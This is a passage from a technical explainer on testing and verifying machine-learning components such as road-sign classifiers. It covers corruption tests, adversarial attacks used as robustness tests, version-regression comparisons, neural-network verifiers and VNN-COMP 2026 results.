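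Passing one metamorphic relation is weak evidence that a component will pass the others. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) tested software that locates people's limbs in images and found that no single relation exposed all the errors.

### Fog, blur and typing errors

Corruption tests imitate the kinds of damage that occur to inputs in use. For images, a widely used set has 15 corruptions, including several kinds of noise and blur, snow, frost, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. For text, testers add typing errors, stray spaces or odd capitals. For sensors other than cameras, they can freeze a reading, drop some values or add a constant offset.

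A model that does better on clean inputs may do worse on corrupted ones. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) gives results for two image classifiers, DeiT and ConvNeXt. A team that replaced DeiT with ConvNeXt would see these changes in accuracy:

| Images | DeiT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.6% | 85.5% |
| Shot noise (grain from low light) | 75.4% | 72.3% |
| Motion blur | 70.9% | 67.3% |
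| Snow | 69.0% | 65.4% |

A suite of clean images would show a gain of about one point, while accuracy in artificial snow fell by more than three.

Where testers add the corruption determines what they test. The road-sign detector's preprocessing removes noise, so adding noise to images saved after that step tests the classifier on inputs it may never receive. Noise added to the raw camera frames goes through preprocessing first, so the test also checks whether that step still handles it.

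### Searching for the worst change

Corruption tests try a few changes that somebody thought of. An adversarial attack instead searches a perturbation set, which is the exact set of changed inputs around a given input that a test considers. A common choice for images is every picture in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a budget ε. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, write the search as a maximisation:

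maximise loss(y, f(x′)) over all x′ within ε of x

Here y is the correct label, and the loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce. It is larger the more wrong the classifier is. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, works as follows:

1. Choose the budget ε, a smaller step size and a maximum number of steps. Start from the original image plus a random change within the budget.
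2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by one step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If a value is now more than ε from the original, bring it back to the limit. Also keep it within the range that the image format allows.
5. Run the classifier on the result. If the answer is wrong, save the image and stop. Otherwise return to step 2, and when the steps run out, try again from another random start.

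For example, take an image with just three pixel values, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose the score for "stop" leads the score for "give way" by

lead = 2 × (first) − 3 × (second) + (third) − 0.58 = 0.22

The attack starts from the original image, with ε set to 0.05 and a step of 0.03. To reduce the lead, it lowers the first and third values and raises the second. After one step the lead is 0.04, and the answer is still "stop". A second step would move each value 0.06 from the original, which exceeds ε, so the attack limits the change to 0.05. The lead is now −0.08, and the classifier answers "give way". Of the eight ways to move all three values by 0.05 up or down, only this one changes the answer, so random noise of the same size would usually leave it unchanged. Real images have thousands of values, so the effects of random changes mostly cancel out, while those of changes chosen by gradient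 add up.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε. It is much quicker than PGD but usually finds fewer errors, because a real network's gradient changes as the input changes.

This attack cannot be applied directly to an LLM. A token cannot be changed by 0.03, so attackers try substitutions such as synonyms and misspellings instead. A customer who rents a model also has no access to its gradients and can only change the input and check the answers.

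An attack's success rate is useful where somebody may attack the system on purpose, or as a measure of how close the inputs lie to a wrong answer. It does not estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. If PGD can fool the classifier on 40% of images, drivers will not see 40% of signs misread, because ordinary conditions rarely produce the exact combination of changes that causes an error.

### Comparing two versions

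Any of these tests can become a regression test. The testers generate the perturbed inputs once, save them, and run the old and new versions of the component on the same files. They then compare the versions only on cases where both get the original input right.

Suppose the testers add artificial fog to the 2,000 road-sign images. Both versions read 1,860 of the clean images correctly, and on the foggy copies of those 1,860 the results are:

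| | Candidate right in fog | Candidate wrong in fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline right in fog | 1,600 | 74 | 1,674 |
| Baseline wrong in fog | 30 | 156 | 186 |
| Total | 1,630 | 230 | 1,860 |

The pass rate falls from 90.0% to 87.6%, and fog now defeats the candidate on 74 signs that the baseline could still read.

The comparison must use only images that both versions read correctly without fog. If a version misreads a clean image, the fault has nothing to do with fog, and the version can even pass by repeating its mistake if the relation only requires an unchanged answer. Scoring each version on all the clean images it reads correctly would also be unfair, because the candidate's score would then include 60 images that the baseline misread. Fog probably spoils those images more easily because they are difficult, so the candidate could look less robust just because it reads more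 signs correctly.

But the restricted comparison leaves out 140 images, including the 40 negative flips and the 60 gains on clean inputs. A candidate that misclassified hundreds of clean images might look very robust on the easy ones that remained. The testers should therefore report accuracy on clean inputs and the number of shared cases alongside the pass rates.

In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) show that accuracy can rise because fewer cases are counted, even when the model gets fewer right. They tested V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, on 506 pairs of clips, in which one clip showed a physically possible event and the other an impossible one. The model judged each pair four times, with a different length of video context each time. They scored the majority verdict and excluded ties. After a change in how the test software used the context, accuracy rose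 from 48.5% to 51.1%, although the number of pairs judged correctly fell from 228 to 226. Accuracy rose only because ties increased from 36 to 64, which left fewer pairs to count.

The model's weights were the same throughout. Huo and colleagues also found a bug in their test software, which had been averaging empty padding into the scores. Fixing it changed the results of 11 pairs but moved accuracy by only 0.2 points. They recommend giving the test software a version number and treating it as part of the system under test. The same applies to the programs that generate fog or typing errors, since a new release of an image library could change the fog they produce.

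### Alteron

Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, built this kind of comparison into a tool for text classifiers. It applies ten metamorphic relations, drawn from the catalogue by Cho and colleagues:

- Four are for classifiers that judge whether a text is positive or negative, such as inserting a "not" or an emphatic adverb.
- Three are for classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, such as negating the second sentence.
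- Three apply to any text and should leave the answer unchanged: extra spaces, different capitalisation and a typing error.

The tool generates the changed texts once, by fixed rules, and stores them with a checksum. It runs each new version on them and compares its pass rate for each relation with that of the earlier version, counting only cases where both versions classified the original text correctly. If the rate has fallen by more than a set threshold, the tool flags a regression. Each relation has a severity setting that determines whether a flag blocks the release or only produces a warning.

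Hossain and colleagues tried the tool on four versions of a BERT-type classifier, connected by three updates: retraining, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate the larger one) and storing the numbers in 8 bits. They made 81 comparisons over nine combinations of data set and relations. The tool flagged 16 regressions, all from the three general relations, and 11 of them blocked the release.

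| Data set | Task | Regressions | Blocking | Reported change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Positive or negative | 4 | 3 | −26.0 points |
| IMDb | Positive or negative | 3 | 3 | −19.1 points |
| SNLI | Does one sentence follow? | 3 | 1 | −7.4 points |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow? | 6 | 4 | −24.4 points |
| AG News | Topic | 0 | 0 | −3.1 points |

Distillation caused the most regressions, and the 8-bit conversion caused only one.

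In the main example, a retraining update on MultiNLI raised accuracy on the original texts from 0.465 to 0.726. But on the 7,513 cases that both versions classified correctly, the pass rate after spaces were inserted fell from 0.691 to 0.447. The retrained version changed its answer on about 1,840 more of these cases than the old version did, and the tool blocked the release.

Whether that was the right decision depends on the texts that users send. The baseline's accuracy was 46.5%, not far above guessing among MultiNLI's three possible answers, so the comparison covered at most 46.5% of the original texts. It left out the many texts that only the candidate classified correctly. If the pass rates were the same on those missing texts, the baseline would classify 0.465 × 0.691, or about 32%, of all texts correctly both before and after the spaces were added. The candidate would classify 0.726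 × 0.447, also about 32%, correctly both times. On this rough estimate, a user whose texts all had stray spaces would notice little difference overall, while a user with clean texts would gain a lot. The candidate would still make at least 1,840 new errors on spaced texts, which may matter to people who relied on those answers.

The study is a pilot, and its count of 16 depends on thresholds whose values Hossain and colleagues do not state. The largest fall listed for an unflagged combination is 4.8 points and the smallest for a flagged one is 7.4, which would fit a threshold of about five points. With 7,513 cases, a fall of 24 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the tool's quick mode samples only a few examples per relation, so a five-point fall there could easily be due to chance.

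Eight engineers and researchers also read the tool's output for a prepared case, and seven correctly named the relation that had blocked the release.

### Robustness negative flips

Angioni and colleagues apply the idea of a negative flip to attacks. A robustness negative flip is a case on which the attack finds no error in the baseline but does find one in the candidate:

robustness negative flip rate = (cases where the attack fails against the baseline and succeeds against the candidate) ÷ all cases

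The attack runs separately against each version, so the two versions usually face different altered images. The perturbation set stays the same and includes the original image, so in a robustness negative flip the baseline must have classified the original correctly. If the candidate misclassifies the original even without an attack, the image counts as both an ordinary and a robustness negative flip. Angioni and colleagues found such double flips to be very rare.

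One experiment used seven published classifiers trained to resist attacks and treated each ordered pair as an update from the first model to the second. The test inputs were 2,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set. The attack ran 50 steps of AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, and could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. Even when the new model was more robust on average, the robustness negative flip rate was roughly 2% to 6%.

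Of the updates examined in detail, the one with the highest robustness negative flip rate, 6.3%, lowered the share of images that the attack could defeat from 41.55% to 40.65%, a net gain of 18 images. At that rate, the new model failed on 126 images where the old one had withstood the attack, but it withstood the attack on 144 where the old one had failed. The seven classifiers came from different research projects, so successive versions of one product might differ less.

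Angioni and colleagues then tested three kinds of further training meant to reduce flips. The first, Yan and colleagues' focal distillation, trains the new model to behave more like the old one on images the old one got right. The second does the same with attacked images. The third, their own robustness-congruent adversarial training, also uses attacked images. It keeps the new model's scores close to its own earlier scores on all images, and close to the old model's scores on images where the old model withstood the attack. The table shows the average change over ten updates, compared with swapping in the new model without further training.

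| Further training | Negative flip rate | Robustness negative flip rate | Images the attack defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation | −1.58 points | +11.05 points | +15.14 points |
| Focal distillation on attacked images | −1.12 points | +2.16 points | +4.38 points |
| Robustness-congruent training | −1.00 points | −0.18 points | +0.29 points |

Focal distillation reduced ordinary negative flips the most but badly damaged robustness. In one update, it lowered the negative flip rate from 3.3% to 1.1%, while the share of images on which the attack succeeded rose from 41% to 84%. Testing only clean images would have missed this damage. Robustness-congruent training avoided the damage but hardly reduced robustness flips, lowering their rate in seven of the ten updates and raising it in three.

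Later work addresses the general problem but does not show how common these flips are in products. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) uses the term "security regression" for malware that a detector caught before an update but misses afterwards. It counts ordinary negative flips on fixed samples and does not run a new attack on each version. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) proposes a way to update models so that they stay robust over time. The range of 2% to 6% is still based on one data set of small photographs and one kind of attack.

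### False relations

A metamorphic relation can be false for some inputs. Mirroring a "turn left" sign gives a valid "turn right" sign, but mirroring a stop sign gives backward lettering that appears on no road. When Cho and colleagues checked 967 reported failures by hand, only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input. One typing-error relation, for example, turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which a careful model might well decline to answer. Other false alarms arose when answers were compared, because the testing program did not always match differently worded replies that both meant "unknown".

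Rerunning failed tests does not separate false alarms from real faults, because a question garbled by a bad change to the input stays garbled on every run. When Cho and colleagues ran the failed tests ten times in all, 46% of the false alarms caused by such changes failed every time, compared with 21% of the real faults.

Comparing two versions removes some of this error, because both receive the same bad cases, but it can also penalise an improvement. For example, if a relation requires a review's score to stay the same when "superb" replaces "great", a candidate that has learned to recognise stronger praise will violate it more often than the baseline.

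Testers can reduce the problem by checking each changed case before it enters the suite. Alteron rejects typing errors that produce another real word, skips capitalisation tests when the classifier's software would make them invalid, and logs every rejected case. People can then inspect the failures that are new in the candidate, which are far fewer than the total. The fog example had 74 new failures, so someone could check whether the sign was still legible in every picture.

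### Artificial and real weather

Artificial corruptions may differ from what the installed sensor records. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tests a range of models that label every pixel of a street scene, using both artificially corrupted pictures and real pictures taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of scores would mean that the artificial results predicted differences between models perfectly.

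| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that artificial corruptions can reliably stand in for real ones when comparing models. That conclusion seems too strong for a safety test of one condition, since artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Two versions of one product are also likely to perform more similarly than a collection of different models, so the tests would have to detect smaller differences.

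Real fog is hard to imitate because its effect depends on distance. In a simple physical model, the share of an object's contrast that reaches the camera is e^(−βd), where d is the distance and β the density of the fog. With β = 0.02 per metre, a sign 20 metres away keeps 67% of its contrast and one 80 metres away keeps 20%. A program that blends the whole picture evenly with grey reduces the contrast of both signs by the same proportion. According to *Failure or Drift?* (2026), a later set, 3D Common Corruptions, uses scene depth for effects such as fog.

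Testers can check an artificial corruption by comparing it with real recordings from the same type of sensor. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) compared how often each pixel value occurred in artificially corrupted images and in real ones taken at the same places, and found similar patterns. Such a comparison can expose fog that is too bright, but it ignores where the pixels are, so shuffling all the pixels of a photograph would leave the counts unchanged.

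A more direct check is to record a few hundred real images in fog with the installed camera and run both versions on them. Artificial fog is useful for regression testing if the versions rank in the same order as on the real images and fail on similar scenes, even if the exact error rates differ. *Failure or Drift?* applies this standard to software that tracks a camera's position, because in such software an error in one frame can affect all later estimates. Testing the physical sensor is part of assessing the whole system.

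### Attacks that find nothing

A classifier may still have an error inside the perturbation set when an attack fails to find one. An image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels has 3,072 values. With a budget of 8/255, each value can take up to 17 whole-number levels, so the set contains up to about 10^3780 images, and a 50-step attack examines only a few dozen of them. The share of images for which the attack finds an error is therefore a lower bound on the share for which one exists, and only a mathematical proof can cover the whole set.

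A lower bound is a poor basis for comparing two versions if the attack works better on one of them. Suppose perturbations within the budget can cause errors on 400 of the 2,000 images with the baseline and on 500 with the candidate. If the attack finds 90% of the baseline's errors and 60% of the candidate's, the counts will be 360 and 300, and the candidate will wrongly appear more robust.

Compression can hide errors from a gradient-based attack. If the candidate rounds its intermediate results to whole numbers, most small changes in the input leave the rounded values unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction to follow. Testers can take the gradients from an unrounded copy of the model, or use an attack that needs only the model's scores.

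Two simple checks help to identify a weak attack. Testers can increase the number of steps and random starts until the attack stops causing the model to misclassify more images. They can also raise the perturbation budget until any image is allowed. An attack that still fails is broken, because the allowed images now include pictures of other signs.

Weak attacks can also make the count of robustness negative flips too high or too low. If an attack misses an error in the baseline but finds one in the candidate, the test shows a regression that may not exist. A real regression can go undetected if the attack misses an error in the candidate. Attacking the baseline twice from different random starts shows how many flips come from the search alone.

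A team may save time by storing the images that fooled the baseline and replaying them on each candidate. This is a sensible way to check that an old weakness has not returned, but it favours the candidate when the two models are compared. The baseline gets every stored image wrong by construction, so the candidate cannot do worse, even if it has weaknesses of its own that these images cannot reveal.

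Replayed attacks sometimes work on other models. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), transferred attacks always succeeded on every model tested when each pixel value could change by up to 16/255. If an old attack still succeeds, the team has found a fault with little effort, but if it fails, the team needs a new attack on the candidate.

*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) compared two ways of making robot-control models resist patches placed in their camera images. The original patches had been made for a different model, so part of the better method's apparent advantage might have come from the mismatch. To check this, the researchers made new patches for each model, with 50,000 optimisation steps each. The better method still raised the robots' success rate from 61.4% to 81.2% on one group of tasks and from 28.6% to 46.6% on another, about the same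 gains as with the old patches.

For a release decision, testers can combine fresh and replayed attacks. They attack both versions with the same perturbation limit and search effort, then try the images that fooled each version on the other. A version fails a case if any of these images fools it. This catches some errors that the search against one version missed and gives both versions the same chance to fail.

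## Proving robustness around a given input

An attack tests only some of the images in a perturbation set, whereas a verifier is a program that analyzes the whole set. If the verifier succeeds, it proves that no image in the set changes the model's answer.

### Local robustness, soundness and completeness

Verifiers of classifiers most often check local robustness. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, define it for a network f, an input x₀ and a tolerance ε:

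for every input x with |x₀ − x| ≤ ε, class(f(x)) = class(f(x₀))

Here class(f(x)) is the class with the highest score. For images, ε usually limits the change to each pixel value, as in PGD. The definition requires only that the predicted class stay the same, even if it is wrong, so testers usually start from images that the classifier classifies correctly. A proof then shows that every image in the set is classified correctly.

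Most verifiers work with a margin, which is the score of the right class minus the score of another class. The classifier is correct when every margin is positive, so the verifier has to show that the smallest margin across all inputs in the perturbation set is above zero. A classifier for 43 types of road sign has 42 margins to check.

A verifier can return "proved", a counterexample or "unknown". Under its stated assumptions, a sound verifier never returns "proved" for a false property. Given enough time, a complete verifier always proves the property or finds a counterexample. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete. In a regression test, a change from "proved" to "unknown" does not by itself show a regression, because the candidate may be just as robust but harder to analyse.

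### Interval and linear bounds on a small network

The following network has two inputs, two hidden units and one margin. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise.

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
m = h1 − 0.5 × h2

At the input (1, 0), both hidden units equal 1 and the margin is 0.5, so the network's answer is correct. Suppose each coordinate can change by up to 0.2, so that x1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and x2 between −0.2 and 0.2.

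The simplest method, interval propagation, calculates a lowest and a highest value for each quantity in turn:

1. x1 − x2 lies between 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, and so does x1 + x2.
2. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing, and h1 and h2 lie between 0.6 and 1.4.
3. The margin is at least 0.6 − 0.5 × 1.4 = −0.1 and at most 1.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1.

Since the lower limit is negative, this neither proves nor disproves robustness. But no input produces a margin of −0.1, because that would require both h1 = 0.6, which needs x1 = 0.8, and h2 = 1.4, which needs x1 = 1.2. Interval propagation loses the information that both units depend on the same x1.

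Keeping the formulas avoids this loss. Both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged, so

m = (x1 − x2) − 0.5 × (x1 + x2) = 0.5 × x1 − 1.5 × x2

The margin is smallest at x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.2, where it is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. It is therefore positive everywhere in the set, so the network is locally robust around (1, 0).

The interval result is an over-approximation, a range that contains every value the network can produce and some it cannot. A verifier that uses it is sound, because if the whole enlarged range is positive, the true range must be too. But the verifier is also incomplete, because a negative value in the enlarged range may not correspond to any input.

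Athavale and colleagues use zonotopes to keep track of shared inputs. A zonotope represents each quantity as a centre plus multiples of unknowns that range from −1 to 1. In the example, x1 = 1 + 0.2a and x2 = 0.2b, so the margin is m = 0.5 + 0.1a − 0.3b. The lowest margin is the centre minus the absolute values of the coefficients, or 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.1, as before.

### Unstable ReLUs and branch and bound

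The formula for the margin was exact because neither ReLU changed its behaviour within the set. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, call a ReLU stable if the range of its input does not cross zero. A stable ReLU either passes every input through unchanged or always returns zero. If the range crosses zero, the ReLU is unstable, and no single linear formula describes it over that range.

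The same network has an unstable ReLU around the input (1, −1) if each coordinate can change by up to 0.9. Then x1 lies between 0.1 and 1.9, and x2 between −1.9 and −0.1. The first ReLU is still stable, since x1 − x2 is at least 0.2, but the second is unstable, since x1 + x2 ranges from −1.8 to 1.8.

A verifier can replace the unstable ReLU with a straight line that lies above it over the whole range. The line from 0 at −1.8 to 1.8 at 1.8 gives

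h2 ≤ 0.5 × (x1 + x2) + 0.9

Substituting this into the margin gives m ≥ 0.75 × x1 − 1.25 × x2 − 0.45, whose smallest value is −0.25. The proof fails because the line overestimates h2.

Branch and bound deals with the two possible behaviours of the ReLU separately:

- If x1 + x2 is negative or zero, h2 = 0 and m = x1 − x2, which is at least 0.2.
- If x1 + x2 is positive, m = 0.5 × x1 − 1.5 × x2, which is at least 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2.

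Every input falls into one of these cases, so the network is robust over the whole set.

In a larger network, the verifier first calculates a bound with all the unstable ReLUs replaced by lines. If that bound is not positive, it picks one unstable ReLU, splits the problem into two cases and calculates a new bound for each. It drops the cases whose bound is positive and splits the others again. It usually also searches for a counterexample, often with PGD, since one wrong answer disproves robustness. Once every ReLU in a case is fixed, the network is linear there and the verifier can calculate the smallest margin exactly. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, apart from rounding error.

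The number of cases can double with each unstable ReLU. Thirty of them can produce about a billion cases, which would take 12 days to check at a millisecond each, and forty would take 35 years. Good bounds usually settle most branches early, but nobody can be sure of that beforehand. Das and colleagues point out that each unstable ReLU also adds some over-approximation, which compounds from layer to layer until the final bounds may be too loose to prove anything.

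*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) shows that an exact method can prove less than an incomplete one because it runs out of time. The paper's tool, also called NNV3, checked one property in 20 cases from ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that compute turning advice to help aircraft avoid collisions. With a limit of 15 minutes per case, exact mode proved the property in 8 cases, refuted it in 3 and ran out of time in 9. Over-approximation, the incomplete method, took 0.69 seconds on average, proved the property in 10 cases, refuted it in 3 and returned "unknown" for 7.

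Developers can also make a network easier to verify. In certified training, they calculate bounds like these during training and adjust the weights to keep the bounds tight. This reduces accuracy, because the training has to optimize for tight bounds as well as correct predictions.

### Randomised smoothing

Bounds and branching require access to the weights, and their cost grows with the network. Randomised smoothing only requires running the classifier, many times for each image. Tumlin and colleagues cite a version for classifiers that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. It works as follows:

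1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the original classifier, called the base classifier, on each copy.
3. Return the class that gets the most votes. This procedure as a whole is the smoothed classifier.

Let p be a lower confidence bound on the probability that the base classifier gives the winning class to a noisy copy. If p is more than one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within this distance of the original:

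radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the image, which moves when the image changes. The winning class loses votes fastest if its boundary is flat and perpendicular to the direction of movement. In that worst case, if a share p of the cloud is on the winning side, the boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the centre. Once the cloud has moved that far, its centre is on the boundary and the vote is tied. After any shorter move, the winning class still has a majority.

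Suppose the pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the base classifier calls 950 of 1,000 noisy copies "stop". The lower 95% confidence bound on the probability of "stop" is about 93.7%, and Φ⁻¹(0.937) is about 1.53, so the radius is 0.25 × 1.53, or 0.38. In a 32 by 32 colour image, that radius covers a change of 0.38 to a single pixel value, or about 1.7/255 to each of the 3,072 values.

The tester should choose the winning class from a separate, smaller set of copies, because using the same votes to pick the winner and estimate its share would bias the estimate upwards. At 95% confidence, up to one certificate in 20 may be wrong, or 100 in a suite of 2,000 images. Raising the confidence to 99.9% lowers the radius in the example only to 0.36.

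More noise allows a larger radius but makes the copies harder to classify. Adding copies increases the radius only slowly. At 95% confidence, the radius is 0.69 if all 1,000 copies agree and 1.00 if all 100,000 agree.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. If the product runs the base classifier once on each camera image, the guarantee does not cover its answers. To use the smoothed classifier with 1,000 noisy copies of each image, a car that takes 30 images a second would have to run the network 30,000 times a second.

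The radius can also reveal a regression that doesn't change the answer. If a candidate labels 900 of the noisy copies "stop" instead of 950, the answer is still "stop", but the radius falls from 0.38 to 0.30.

NNV3 has a probabilistic mode with a weaker guarantee. It runs the network on thousands of random samples from the perturbation set and calculates a region that should contain nearly all the outputs. In one experiment with TinyYOLO, a network that locates objects in images, Tumlin and colleagues used 9,230 samples per property. This gave them 99.9% confidence that a new random sample would have at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the region. Up to one sample in a thousand could still produce an output outside it, and an attacker would look for those samples. Smoothing covers every image within the radius, if its estimate of the votes is right.

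### Results of VNN-COMP 2026

Research groups have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The organisers ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each case consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 cases, up from 16 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

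The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 cases (94%), proving 1,982 and refuting 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit per case | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and chatbot questions (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
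| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road signs, with weights of +1 or −1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs in 200 classes (Tiny ImageNet) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
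| Photographs, VGG-16 network | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every case for VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, but only 61.5% of those for transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's ReLUs stable. The transformers contain operations other than ReLUs, and their properties allow every pixel value to change by up to 1/255.

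No tool proved robustness in any of the road-sign cases. The benchmark covers only three images for each of three networks, at five perturbation sizes, so the result can't be generalized to all road-sign classifiers. But one of these networks classifies 96% of the German test signs correctly, which again shows that a network can score well on a test set and still make errors on images close to those in it.

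SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs a PGD attack, tries linear bounds and then stops. On a benchmark of malware classifiers it proved 120 cases, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 of the 139 cases that the leading tools proved. A team with a small, well-behaved network can therefore start with simple bounds and use branch and bound for the remaining cases.

The designers choose the cases, so these percentages do not estimate the share of ordinary images that a verifier can settle. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, they left out images whose robustness a simple bound could prove. For the transformers, they also left out images on which a strong attack had found an error.

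Kaulen used certified training to produce six image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on the complete test set of 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One CIFAR-10 network classified 83.5% of the images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, it was also provably robust to changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value, and 6.6% of the cases timed out. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified only 57.2% correctly and was provably robust for 35.5%.

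Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition has no comparable check for a proof. When tools disagree, the organisers accept "proved" unless the other tool supplies a valid counterexample. On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT returned "proved" for all 200 cases, while the next best tool proved 123. The attackable images had been removed from this benchmark, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, so its perfect score on the transformer benchmark needs confirmation.

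More established tools also had errors. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code. Even a sound method can have bugs in its implementation. Some benchmarks test for such bugs with cases whose answers the designers already know, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a team that relies on a proof for a safety argument would do well to run two independently written verifiers.

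### What verifiers have certified for language models

None of the 24 benchmarks in the main track involves a model that writes text. The closest is safeNLP, whose networks classify sentences, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A larger language model first turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of 30 numbers, which a network with 4,000 parameters then classifies. The benchmark's designers generated variants of each sentence by changing characters, words or phrasing, and computed the smallest box containing all their embeddings. The verifier then had to prove that the network gives the right class to every point in the box.

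Such a proof covers the small classifier but not the language model that produces the embeddings. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The 662 refutations are hard to interpret because a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence.

Researchers have worked for several years on verifying transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, and Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT* (2026) as a step towards verifying large GPT models. NNV3 cannot yet handle models that generate text one token at a time, or attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different words. The designers of the competition's vision transformers deliberately kept them small, with two or three layers. An LLM with 7 billion parameters, modest by current standards, is about 50 times the size of VGG-16.

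Apart from size, verifying a language model is difficult because both the allowed input changes and the property to prove are hard to define. For an image, "no pixel value changes by more than 2/255" defines a perturbation set precisely, but nobody has an equally precise definition of every sentence that means the same as a given one. A verifier also needs a property of the model's scores, such as a positive margin. It could in principle prove that the next token stays the same, but not that the answer is still true, because truth is not a property of the scores.

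If the set of inputs is small, a tester can run every case instead of using a verifier. For example, if three words in a prompt each have three acceptable synonyms, there are 64 versions of the prompt. On a deterministic server, 64 correct answers prove that the model is robust on this set. With 20 such words, there are about a trillion versions, which is too many to run.

### Small neighbourhoods and the inputs met in use

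The main objection to local robustness proofs is that they cover only small neighbourhoods of chosen points, while a manufacturer needs to know how the component will behave on the inputs it will receive. Two photographs of the same stop sign, taken a second apart from a moving car, differ by far more than 2/255 in many pixels, so a proof that holds within that distance of the first photograph does not cover the second.

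Perturbation sets based on physical changes can also be small. In VNN-COMP's MetaRoom benchmark, the verifier has to show that an indoor robot's classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 cases and refuted 6, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. Another benchmark uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits and proves that a classifier labels them all correctly. The relevance of this result depends on how realistic the generated digits are.

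Local proofs on a random sample of inputs can be used to estimate how often a component is robust in actual use. Suppose the 2,000 images in the road-sign suite are a random sample of what the camera records, and a verifier proves that the classifier is right and robust to changes of up to 2/255 on 1,500 of them. Then this holds for an estimated 75% of images on the road, with a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 77%. Each proof covers every change of that size to its image, so the remaining uncertainty is about which images the camera will record.

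Small control networks can avoid the problem, because a proof may cover all their inputs. VNN-COMP includes 12 cases in which the network's inputs are the two to six numbers that describe the state of a controlled system. The verifier must show that a safety condition holds in every state within fixed limits. Three tools settled all 12 cases, proving 6 and refuting 6. This approach does not work for the road-sign classifier, because its images have thousands of pixels and nobody can write down which combinations of them show a stop sign.

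### Confidence-based global robustness

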